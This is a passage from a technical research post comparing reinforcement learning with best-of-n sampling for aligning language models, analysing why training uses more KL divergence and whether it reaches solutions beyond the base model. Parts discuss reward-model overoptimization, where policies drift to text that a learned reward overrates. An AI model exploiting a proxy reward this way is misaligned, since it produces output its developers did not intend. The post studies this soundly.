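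PPO's built-in limit on each update also acts as a penalty on the KL between a recent policy and the new one. It seems to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues say they don't know why. The explicit penalty acts on the total distance from π0 and pulls the policy back towards it, while PPO's limit only shortens the next step and never reverses an earlier one. If the extra steps caused by that pull lead to the overoptimization, PPO's limit would avoid it, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

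### Whether other algorithms need less KL

If the path matters, algorithms that choose their steps differently should have different reward–KL curves. REBEL is a good test because Gao, Chang and colleagues designed it to approximate mirror descent. It samples pairs of responses and fits the change in their log-probabilities to the difference in their rewards, with no clipping or value function. If the fit were perfect, each update would be an exact tilt. The researchers compared REBEL with PPO and DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with three seeds per method. PPO, REBEL and a repeated version of DPO, which samples new responses from the current policy in each round, all used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05.

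| Model size | Method | Gain in reward-model score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 0.61 | 29.6 |
| 1.4 billion | Repeated DPO | 2.24 | 29.7 |
| 1.4 billion | PPO | 2.25 | 29.3 |
| 1.4 billion | REBEL | 2.35 | 32.6 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 2.78 | 64.3 |
| 2.8 billion | Repeated DPO | 2.75 | 28.1 |
| 2.8 billion | PPO | 2.75 | 27.2 |
| 2.8 billion | REBEL | 2.82 | 29.0 |

REBEL reached the highest reward of the three methods that sample from the current policy, but it also used the most KL. If reward grows with the square root of KL, PPO at REBEL's KL would have gained about 2.37 with the smaller model and 2.84 with the larger one, compared with REBEL's 2.35 and 2.82. On these figures the two are equally efficient, so REBEL's update rule, which was built to imitate tilting, saved no KL. Ordinary DPO, which learns from a fixed set of human comparisons, did much worse. With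 the larger model, it needed 2.4 times PPO's KL to reach almost the same reward, and with the smaller one it gained only about a quarter as much. Sampling from the current policy seems to matter more than the exact form of the update.

These are single end points, and a full curve could show differences at lower KL. They are also little help in estimating the distance from the frontier, which depends on how widely the base policy's scores vary on each prompt. If the standard deviation were 1, PPO's gain of 2.25 would need at least 2.5 nats, and PPO would have used nearly twelve times that minimum. If it were 0.5, the minimum would be 10.1 nats, and PPO would have used about three times as much.

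Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO won more comparisons than PPO on every dataset they tried, but they plotted KL only for RLOO and RAFT, a method that repeatedly fine-tunes the model on the best of its own samples. With a light KL penalty, both settled at the same KL, but RLOO had higher reward. With heavier penalties, RAFT had lower reward and higher KL than RLOO. Algorithms can therefore differ in efficiency even with the same reward model and number of samples, although the researchers did not study overoptimization.

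Newer recipes mostly aim to keep training stable rather than to limit KL from the base policy. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty on this KL to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3 have none. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they dropped it. Long tool-using runs become unstable because the policy being trained differs from the copy that generates the samples, which is slightly older or numerically different. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, a 2026 method, estimates the divergence between those two policies and ignores tokens where it is too large. Like PPO's clipping, this limits each update but not the total distance from the base policy.

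## Explanation three: a choice among whole responses is costly to write into next-token probabilities

Best-of-n ranks finished responses, whereas a trained model writes one token at a time and can't take a token back. If a response goes wrong in its last sentence, best-of-n can discard it, but a trained model has to avoid whatever makes the bad ending likely before it writes that ending. This could produce a KL gap even with a perfect optimizer, if no network of practical size could reproduce the efficient distribution over whole responses token by token.

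*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) explains that a distribution that scores whole objects is often simpler to represent than one that builds each object step by step, but sampling from it takes much more computation. Best-of-n does this extra computation for every answer, while a model trained to copy best-of-n does it during training.

### Best-of-n as next-token probabilities

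Best-of-n multiplies the base probability of each response y by a weight w(y) = n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the response's rank among the base policy's responses. We can turn any distribution over responses into next-token probabilities without losing anything, and for best-of-n it takes three steps:

1. Let s be the beginning of a response. The probability that best-of-n returns a response starting with s is the sum of π0(y)·w(y) over all responses y that start with s.
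2. Each π0(y) is the probability of s times the probability of the rest given s. Taking π0(s) out of the sum leaves the average of w over the base policy's own completions of s. Call this average W(s). The probability in step 1 is then π0(s)·W(s).
3. The same holds for s followed by a token a. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the next-token probability:

π_n(a | s) = π0(a | s) · W(s, a) / W(s)

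So best-of-n multiplies each token's base probability by the expected weight after the token, divided by the expected weight before it. If the base policy finishes a response from s, W(s)/n is the probability that the result beats n−1 fresh responses from the base policy. Before the first token this probability is 1/n, so W is 1. I will call W(s) the promise of s.

The weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ assumes that the base policy never writes the same response twice. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of a response as (F + p)ⁿ − Fⁿ, where p is its base probability and F is the chance that a base response scores lower. Dividing this probability by p gives the exact weight, and the three steps work as before.

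Exponential tilting has the same form, with exp(reward/β) as the weight. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves this with the same steps. If the reward is pass or fail and we keep only responses that pass, a token's multiplier is the chance of passing after that token divided by the chance before it. *Q-Steer* (2026), a paper on generating molecules, identifies this kind of correction as a Doob h-transform, a standard construction in probability theory.

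The log multipliers along a response add up to log w(y), so all of best-of-n's KL comes from tokens that change the promise. A token that doesn't change the promise keeps its base probability. If policy-gradient training changes that probability, the result is the off-target drift described in the first explanation.

### What the network has to forecast

To copy best-of-n exactly, the network must compute, for every possible next token, the chance that a response continuing with that token would beat the n − 1 other samples. This chance differs from the average quality of the responses that continue with that token.

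Suppose the base policy opens an answer in one of two ways, equally often. The safe opening always leads to a rank between 0.25 and 0.75. The risky opening is equally likely to lead to the top quarter or the bottom quarter. Both have an average rank of 0.5, and best-of-2 uses them equally often. But best-of-4 uses the risky opening 69% of the time and best-of-16 uses it 99% of the time, because the best of many draws is usually in the top quarter, which only the risky opening can reach. For best-of-16, the choice of opening contributes 0.64 nats, about a third of the total KL of 1.84.

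PPO's value function predicts average reward, so at the start of training it gives no reason to prefer the risky opening. Training could still come to favour that opening in two stages. The network would first have to learn to steer the risky opening towards a good ending, which would raise the opening's average reward, and only then would updates make the opening itself more likely. If the network can't predict early enough which ending is coming, the second stage never starts.

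Even a simple reward makes the tilted policy's next-token probabilities more complicated than the base model's. In the Markov setting of Balasundaram and Rameshwar, the base model uses the same probabilities at every step, but the tilted policy's probabilities also depend on how many tokens remain, and they settle to fixed values only far from the end. A model that doesn't track its position could therefore match the tilted policy over most of a long response and get the last part wrong.

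The network's ordinary outputs can represent these forecasts. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) treats each next token as an action in a decision problem and shows that, for the best policy under a KL penalty, the model's logits predict total future reward. It also shows that any language model is optimal in this sense for some reward given token by token. Any difficulty would therefore be in computing the right forecast from the text so far.

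### Ten coins and an even number of heads

An extreme case shows how much KL a bad forecast can add. The base policy writes L tokens, each heads or tails with probability ½, and the reward is 1 if the number of heads is even and 0 otherwise. Half of all sequences have reward 1, so choosing among whole sequences requires a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any L.

Until the last token is chosen, fair flips for the remaining coins would give an even number of heads with probability one half, whatever the policy has written so far. The exact next-token policy therefore flips the first L−1 coins fairly and picks the last token to make the total even. To do this, it only needs to track whether the number of heads so far is odd.

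Now take a policy that can't see earlier tokens. It can only give each position t its own fixed probability of heads, p_t. The chance of an even total is

½ · (1 + product over t of (1 − 2p_t))

This equals 1 only if every factor is 1 or −1, so the policy must fix every token in advance. Each fixed token adds log 2 to the KL, for a total of L·log 2. For L = 10 that is 6.9 nats, ten times the KL of choosing among whole sequences.

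The ratio is worse for smaller gains. For ten coins, the cheapest policy of this kind spreads the change equally over all positions:

| Chance of an even number of heads | Least KL (nats) | Least KL without seeing earlier tokens (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 3.6 | about 720 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 5.5 | 42 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 6.9 | 10 |

This is the extreme case, because a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes every earlier token as input. A transformer's errors would be milder and would come from computing incorrectly what those tokens imply.

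Suppose a network correctly predicts the parity of the first nine coins 79% of the time, and it changes only the last token's probabilities. If it always picks the last token that would make the total even according to its prediction, the total is even 79% of the time and the KL is 0.69 nats. The minimum KL for that success rate is 0.18 nats, so the network uses almost four times the minimum. If it favors that token only slightly, it uses about three times the minimum for the lower success rate it reaches.

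The factor of three follows from the previous section's formula for small changes, in which the KL for a given gain is the minimum KL divided by the squared correlation between the log density ratio and the reward. A guess that is right 79% of the time has a correlation of 0.58 with the truth, and 0.58 squared is about one third. The same formula applies to longer texts with many uncertain tokens, so a network that could forecast only a third of the variance in reward, counting each token's contribution as it writes that token, would need three times the minimum KL for a small gain.

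So forecasting errors could explain the whole gap, but only if the forecasts were poor. With a correlation of 0.9, the network would use only 1.2 times the minimum KL divergence.

### Changing only the reward: vBoN

Researchers have tested this explanation, mostly unintentionally, by training models to imitate best-of-n. If the obstacle is expressing a choice among whole responses as next-token probabilities, these models should fall short of best-of-n whatever the training method.

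Amini and colleagues trained a model to minimize its KL from the best-of-n policy, a method they call vBoN. They prove a lower bound on this objective that, apart from a constant factor, is

average of log u − (1/(n−1)) · KL from the base policy

This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, except that the log of the response's rank replaces its reward. In their experiments, the bound worked about as well as the full objective. They kept PPO, so vBoN and their PPO baseline differ mainly in what they reward. To estimate ranks, they drew samples from the base policy for each prompt before training. On all 5,000 prompts, estimates from 250 samples were statistically indistinguishable from estimates from 600.

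In the main test, a GPT-2 model that had already learned from movie reviews continued the first two to eight tokens of a review, and the reward was the probability that a classifier gave to positive sentiment. The researchers trained 32 or 33 models per method at different strengths of regularization. They then marked the Pareto front, the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, and counted how many came from each method:

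| Method | Share of the front for win rate against KL | Share of the front for average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-n itself did better than all of them. The researchers plotted its KL using the usual upper-bound formula, which can make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out.

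The average-reward column is the fairer comparison with PPO, because PPO was not trained to maximize win rate. Its result is also more surprising, because the optimum of PPO's penalized objective lies on the reward–KL frontier, while vBoN's optimum, best-of-n, falls slightly short of it. Yet vBoN produced more of the front, so PPO must often have stopped short of its optimum.

I think the most likely reason is that log u is an easier reward to train on. For every prompt, it has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 over the base policy's responses, whereas classifier scores may vary widely on one prompt and barely on another. Log u also falls steeply among the worst responses and is nearly flat among the best. Whatever the reason, both methods used the same network and algorithm, so this part of the gap doesn't come from the network being generally unable to represent efficient policies.

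Each method's share of the Pareto front shows which method was ahead, but not by how many nats of KL divergence. The PPO baseline also used a library's default settings, and better settings might have narrowed the difference.

A second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, is less informative about KL because Amini and colleagues compared the models across sampling temperatures instead of levels of KL. They also treated n = 100 for vBoN as equivalent to a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 for PPO, but by their own conversion that coefficient corresponds to n = 21. vBoN and PPO performed about equally at the higher temperatures (0.75 and 1), and vBoN did better at the lower ones. Temperature 1 leaves the trained policy unchanged, so vBoN's advantage appeared mainly when sampling changed the policy further. Best-of-100 again had the highest win rate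 and average reward.

### Learning from best-of-n samples

The most obvious way to copy best-of-n is to fine-tune the model on the winning responses. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this would reproduce the best-of-n policy exactly. In practice it has worked badly for both groups that tried it. Gui and colleagues found only marginal improvement over the base policy. Amini and colleagues trained 32 models this way, with n from 10 to 600, and found that the models moved too far from the base policy for the reward they gained.

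One cause is probably that each sample carries little information about selection. A 100-token response might have a log-probability of around −100 under the base policy, mostly from ordinary variation in wording, while the KL divergence of best-of-8 from the base policy is only 1.2 nats per response. The training data therefore consist mostly of wording that the base policy already predicts about as well as possible, with a faint signal from selection. With few samples, the model can fail to learn this signal, as Gui and colleagues saw, or memorize the wording of particular samples, which raises KL without raising reward.

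BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, adds the worst of the n responses. The researchers proved that, under the best-of-n policy, the log density ratio of the best response exceeds that of the worst by a fixed average amount:

(n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1))

For n = 8 this is 18 nats. Most of it comes from the worst response, whose log density ratio averages about −17, compared with 1.2 for the best response. To copy best-of-n, a model therefore mostly has to avoid bad responses very reliably, which is hard if what makes them bad appears only late in the text.

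BoNBoN combines two losses. One raises the probability of the best response, and the other moves the difference between the two log density ratios towards the fixed amount. Gui and colleagues trained it on the same tasks as their DPO and IPO models, with n from 2 to 8. The reward model that ranked the training samples also scored the results, so proxy and gold reward were the same. At a given KL, BoNBoN had a higher win rate than DPO or IPO, whether those methods were trained on the original preference pairs or on the best and worst samples BoNBoN used. It also came closer to best-of-n than fine-tuning on the winners alone did. They didn't compare it with PPO.

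Amini and colleagues did, and BoNBoN performed poorly in their movie-review test. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but the choice of n may matter more. Amini and colleagues tried values up to 512, where the formula gives a difference of about 3,500 nats between the best response and the worst. No short review has a log-probability anywhere near that low under a sensible model, so a model could meet the target only by making the worst response practically impossible. At n = 8 the target is extreme but attainable.

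### Copying best-of-2 repeatedly: BOND

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *BOND*, a method from Google DeepMind. Their objective mixes fine-tuning on best-of-n samples with a policy gradient that rewards high ranks, much like vBoN. They tested it on news summaries, with a reward model that scores whether the article supports the summary. Fine-tuning alone raised the ranks least, as the other two groups also found. The policy gradient alone did as well as the mixture on rank, but only the mixture brought the model close to best-of-8 in both directions of KL divergence.

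The model can also be trained in rounds, which avoids the need for a large n. In each round, it learns to copy best-of-2 of an anchor, a recent version of itself. Best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 policy is best-of-4, another round gives best-of-8, and ten rounds give best-of-1,024. On the news summaries, training in rounds had essentially the same trade-off between rank and KL as copying best-of-n directly with a large n.

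Each round doubles n, so exact copying would add about 0.69 nats of KL per round once n is large. If each round took the same number of updates, KL would then grow linearly over training. Sessa and colleagues report a steady, linear increase for their full method, J-BOND, so that increase needn't be a sign of random noise.

J-BOND draws only two anchor samples per prompt. It gives the model's own response a penalty of −log 16 if it scores below both samples, and 0 otherwise. A response of median rank falls below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is −log 2, which is the log of its rank as a fraction, 1/2. Sessa and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 7B model with J-BOND and compared the results with those of a policy-gradient method at four strengths of KL penalty, from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL than the policy-gradient method did at any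 of the four strengths. Google also used J-BOND to train its released Gemma 1.1 models.

In a smaller comparison in the same work, the researchers trained Gemma 7B twice, once updating the anchor every 50 steps and once letting it follow the model as a running average. Reward rose similarly in both runs, but KL was much lower with the running average. Both runs used the same network, data and reward, so the extra KL with periodic updates can't come from having to write selection into next-token probabilities. The smoother path lowered KL, which supports the second explanation. On Gemma 2B, a stronger penalty for moving away from the anchor also improved the trade-off between reward and KL.

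The comparison of J-BOND with the policy-gradient runs shows that a better objective and a smoother path reduce KL on a model of practical size. It has no curve for best-of-n itself, so it doesn't show how much excess KL remains.

### Keeping the selection outside the network

Some later work leaves part of the selection to best-of-n instead of training all of it into the policy. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) trains a model to make the best of k samples as good as possible. It cites evidence that training for the success of a single sample usually reduces variety, which lowers the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. Under this approach the network only has to produce a varied set that contains a good answer, without predicting which attempt will work.

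Other methods estimate separately how promising a partial response is and use that estimate while the model is writing. *TreeBoN* (2024) combines best-of-n with a tree search over partial responses, and predicts their final reward from token-level rewards implied by a DPO-trained model. *Q-Steer* learns a value for each possible next token and uses it to shift the probabilities. It stresses that the value must depend on the token, since a single number for the text so far can't change the odds between two continuations. It also notes that its learned value is not the exact correction. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) defines a token's exact value for answers that a program can check. This value combines the checker's verdict on every possible continuation with how likely that continuation is.

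Such methods would help test the third explanation. If a separate forecaster brought a model close to best-of-n at the same KL, and training the policy alone did not, the trained policy's weakness would be forecasting.

### What the copying experiments leave unexplained

In the copying experiments, better objectives and smoother training close part of the gap to best-of-n without any change to the network, so the second explanation accounts for that part. The rest could come from the network's inability to predict how promising a partial response is, from too little data, or from imperfect training, and these experiments don't distinguish among the three.

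Two observations suggest that the loss from writing a choice among whole responses into next-token probabilities is modest. In the movie-review test, sentiment builds up word by word, so the beginning of a review is a good guide to the rest. That makes it close to the easiest case for forecasting, and vBoN still fell short of best-of-n. GPT-2 is a small model, though, and a larger one might have forecast better.

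A larger policy should predict more accurately which partial responses will turn out well, and so need less KL. The other observation is that policy size had little effect on the KL at which gold reward peaked in Gao and colleagues' experiments. However, they tested only two sizes, and a fivefold increase may not improve the predictions by much.

The proxy reward in those experiments, however, came from a model that scored whole responses, so the policy had to anticipate the score before it had finished writing. Nobody knows how predictable such scores are halfway through an answer. If the score depends mostly on tone and format, the first sentence may determine most of it. If it depends on whether the conclusion is right, a token near the end may decide it, and the problem becomes more like the coin example.

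### Separating representation, data and training

Researchers could separate the three causes in a small artificial language. With four possible tokens and responses of ten tokens, there are about a million responses and 350,000 beginnings, few enough to compute the promise of every one exactly. The reward should come from a fixed network that reads the whole response, and the policy must be much smaller than a table of all beginnings, or it could simply memorize the answers. The same policy network would then learn best-of-n in three ways:

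| Training | What its distance from best-of-n would measure |
|---|---|
| On the exact next-token probabilities at every beginning | The cost of representation, once longer training no longer helps |
| On sampled winners, in growing numbers | The cost of representation plus that of limited data |
| With PPO on log rank, and unlimited fresh samples | The cost of representation plus that of imperfect training |

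Repeating the first row with larger networks would show how quickly the cost of representation shrinks.

The artificial language can't show how predictable real reward models are, but researchers could measure that without training a policy. They would have the base policy complete a given beginning many times, then average the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ of the resulting responses to estimate the beginning's promise. At the start of a response, an estimate within 10% takes about 130 completions for best-of-4 and about 3,100 for best-of-64, so a small n is much more practical.

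They would then train a copy of the policy network to predict these averages from the beginning alone, and test it on new prompts. If it could account for 90% of the variance in reward, summed over tokens, representation would raise the KL needed for small gains by only about a tenth. If it could account for only a third, representation alone could explain a threefold gap. In that case the comparison should also include a much larger copy, which would predict better if the limit came from the policy's size but not if it came from the text itself.

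## Explanation four: training reaches responses that sampling cannot

Under the first three explanations, reinforcement learning's extra KL is wasted. Under the fourth, part of it lets reinforcement learning reach good responses that the base policy would almost never produce, while best-of-n can only choose among the base policy's own samples. Comparing the two methods, Gao and colleagues write that best-of-n "searches very locally around the initial policy", whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from wherever the last step ended.

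### The cap on best-of-n

Best-of-n can return a response from a given set only if at least one of its n draws lands in that set. If a single draw from the base policy lands there with probability p, the probability that at least one of n draws does is at most n·p. Best-of-n therefore can't make any set of responses more than n times as likely, whatever the reward model, so the winner's log density ratio is never above log n, which is 4.2 for best-of-64 and 11.0 for best-of-60,000.

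Training has no such cap. Suppose the responses with some property have a total base probability of e⁻³⁰, about one in ten trillion. Best-of-60,000 returns one of them at most 6 times in a billion. A trained policy can write only these responses, and its KL is 30 nats if it keeps their relative probabilities under the base policy. If it writes them one time in ten, and keeps the base policy's relative probabilities both inside and outside the set, its KL is 2.7 nats, less than that of best-of-64.

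Whether best-of-n can reach a kind of response depends on the total probability of all responses of that kind. Any single long response is extremely unlikely, yet best-of-n routinely returns such responses. It will almost never return a kind of response that is still that unlikely when the probabilities of all its members are added together.

Readers of the paper by Gao and colleagues argued about the 30-nat figure online. One suggested that training, unlike sampling, can produce text that has zero probability under the base policy. Another replied that a language model gives every token some probability, unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens or the computer rounds their probabilities to zero, so enough samples would turn up anything that reinforcement learning writes. But the same reader added that reinforcement learning routinely finds text 30 or more nats from the base policy, and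 that best-of-n with n = e³⁰ is impractical.

That reader also doubted that best-of-e³⁰ would be clearly safe. The highest-scoring of ten trillion responses may well be one that the reward model badly overrates. The answer was that reinforcement learning, with the same 30 nats, might find a different and worse solution with an equally high score, so distance alone wasn't the worry. The fourth explanation requires some remote responses to be good, which neither side assumed.

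Training can reach, in steps, responses that are too rare to sample at the start. With 500 responses per batch, one from a set with base probability e⁻³⁰ would appear about once in 20 billion batches. But suppose these responses combine six independent choices, each with a base probability of e⁻⁵ (one in 148) and each adding 1 to the reward. A batch of 500 contains three or four examples of each choice, so training can make all six common, and their combination then becomes common too. Best-of-60,000 can only select a combination that already appears among its samples. Its winner usually has two of the six choices, and about 30% of the time it has three.

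### Reach does not by itself use more KL

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaks higher with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, which supports the claim that reinforcement learning gets further. Whether this explains why reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence at the same gold reward is a separate question.

In the example with six choices, training doesn't need more KL than best-of-n for the same reward. Best-of-60,000 averages about 2.3 choices per response at a KL of 8.1 nats. (The standard formula gives 10, but it overstates the KL when many responses have the same score.) A policy that makes each choice 38.5% of the time has the same average reward at 7.6 nats, even though further training could take it all the way to six. In general, exponential tilting never needs more KL than best-of-n for a reward that both can reach, wherever the good responses lie.

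Reach can therefore raise the KL at equal reward only if reinforcement learning sets out towards remote responses while nearby ones would still do. For an illustration, let the base policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and add one remote kind of response with base probability e⁻³⁰ and a reward of 8. Suppose training moves straight towards the remote kind and leaves everything else unchanged:

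| Average reward | Share of remote responses | KL of the trained policy (nats) | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 19% | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 3.0 | 38% | 10.6 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 4.27 | 53% | 15.3 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

At an average reward of 8, the trained policy has a KL of 30 nats. Best-of-n would reach the same reward at nearly the same KL, but it would need about 50 trillion samples, enough that the draws almost always include a remote response. So a policy that ends training about as efficient as best-of-n can look very inefficient during training, especially early on.

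This explanation fits the beginning of training poorly. Reinforcement learning learns only from its own samples, which at first come from the base policy, so best-of-n with a modest n would also have found the responses it reinforces in the first updates. Because responses share weights, an update can also make unsampled responses more likely, but the reward hasn't yet distinguished the good ones from the bad. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning had a lower gold reward than best-of-n at the same proxy score early in training. We would expect the opposite if it were already finding unusually good responses that the base policy rarely produces.

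### Problems that the base model can't solve

Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, allow a more direct test of whether training reaches responses that sampling cannot. Researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If a program picks out the correct answer, pass@k is also the average reward of best-of-k.

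Pass@k can be converted into a KL divergence, because a policy that always solves a problem must diverge from the base model by at least −log p nats, where p is the base model's chance of success per attempt. This minimum is about 7 nats for a problem that the base model solves once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on checked answers, at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 at three sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds. At 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems.

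In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-style problems with GRPO, and tested it on 821 others:

| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than doubled the single-attempt score, but best-of-256 with a perfect checker would still have scored about 40 points higher. Another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model solved those 19 and four more. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution was sound.

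Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, left single-attempt accuracy about the same. But the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was much lower, so the penalty did not preserve the base model's rarer solutions.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks, which extends the search to nearly 10 nats. Like the online reply, they point out that no response has a probability of exactly zero, so they measure which problems a model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts. Their main test case was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained for unusually long and credited with solving problems beyond its base model. Four of those developers were among Wu's co-authors. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed to solve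 175 that its base model did.

Much of the apparent gain in reach vanished with more attempts. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL answered 96% correctly at the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a few kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts. So training sometimes extends a model's reach, at least within the numbers of attempts tested, but this was the smaller effect in all of Wu and colleagues' overall comparisons.

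Newer work on released models supports this. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their base models on physics and mathematics, using eight attempts per problem. Yang counted a problem as beyond a model only if all eight attempts finished within the token limit and were wrong. To get the net gain from training, Yang took the problems beyond the base model that the trained model solved and subtracted those beyond the trained model that the base model solved. This gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. With only eight attempts, problems that the base model rarely solves would often have counted as beyond it. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by sampling again or reading the answers, and 3.5% of them still appeared to be solvable only by the trained model.

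*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so reaching a correct response to each probably required only a few nats of KL divergence.

### Evidence that training does go further

Several groups dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that an overall fall in pass@k can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256. But the training can still make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems.

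In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes over its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. But early in training, some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts became solvable, even as a larger number stopped being solvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

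*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a similar early gain in a model with a trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 increased at the start of training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. Both results suggest that training extends a model's reach somewhat early on, when KL is presumably still small. Part of this gain may come from better-formed answers, though. Yue and colleagues note that base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical answers, and a model that learns to state its answer properly will solve more problems at any number of attempts. The base policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments had already learned from human demonstrations, so they had less to gain in this way.

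The clearest case of new solutions comes from an artificial task. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small transformer on made-up rules for rewriting strings of letters. They then used GRPO to train it to reduce a string to a single letter within 256 tokens, with a reward that depended only on the format and the final letter. On the harder levels, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts that combine several rules in one step. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every step the model wrote.

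On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. With no successes on these 32 problems, the pretrained model's average chance of success per attempt is below about 0.009% (at 95% confidence), so solving them every time would take at least 9.3 nats of KL divergence on average. This is good evidence that training can go further than best-of-1,000, but not that the solutions were beyond best-of-60,000, which can reach sets of responses about 11 nats away.

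The gain appeared late. Reinforcement learning first made the single-rule steps more reliable. Combined steps began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps around iteration 12,500. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers worked faster at first but then stalled. If the model had rarely seen one reduction follow another during pretraining, reinforcement learning never reliably learned the shortcuts. The researchers conclude that the base model provides the ingredients and training combines them, much as in the example with six choices.

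The test was repeated with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels where the circuits were too long to solve one step at a time, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits per level, within 16 attempts each. Its starting policy rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes related findings in other synthetic tasks, where models that had learned basic skills separately solved new kinds of problems after reinforcement learning.

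Hard problems can also give reinforcement learning nothing to learn from. With GRPO, if every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt is average for its group and the update is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average across five starting models. They then added worked solutions from a stronger model for 20 problems near the limit of what each model could solve, and repeated this in three rounds with reinforcement learning in between. Pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models'. Because the worked solutions came from outside, this gain is better evidence of where the limit lies than of what reinforcement learning can do without help.

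### Learned rewards

These results carry over only partly to a learned reward model, for several reasons.

A reward model gives every response its own score, so it can rank a group of attempts even when a checker would fail them all. Training therefore always has a signal and can move towards remote responses in small steps, so reinforcement learning may reach further with a reward model than with a checker. But the score has no natural maximum. Once a policy answers a problem correctly every time, a checker gives it no reason to change, whereas a reward model may keep giving higher scores to stranger and stranger text. Remote responses are also the least like the reward model's training data, so a high score for one is less trustworthy than a pass from a checker.

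A trained model can also have a very large KL from the base model without solving any new problems. It might answer a question that the base model could already answer, but with a response the base model would never have written. Yue and colleagues checked for this on two problems and found that the base model gave the trained model's responses about as much probability per token as its own more likely responses. However, they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is too coarse to rule out a large KL. Two 1,000-token responses with perplexities of 1.20 and 1.24 would be hard to tell apart on a plot, but their log-probabilities differ by 33 nats.

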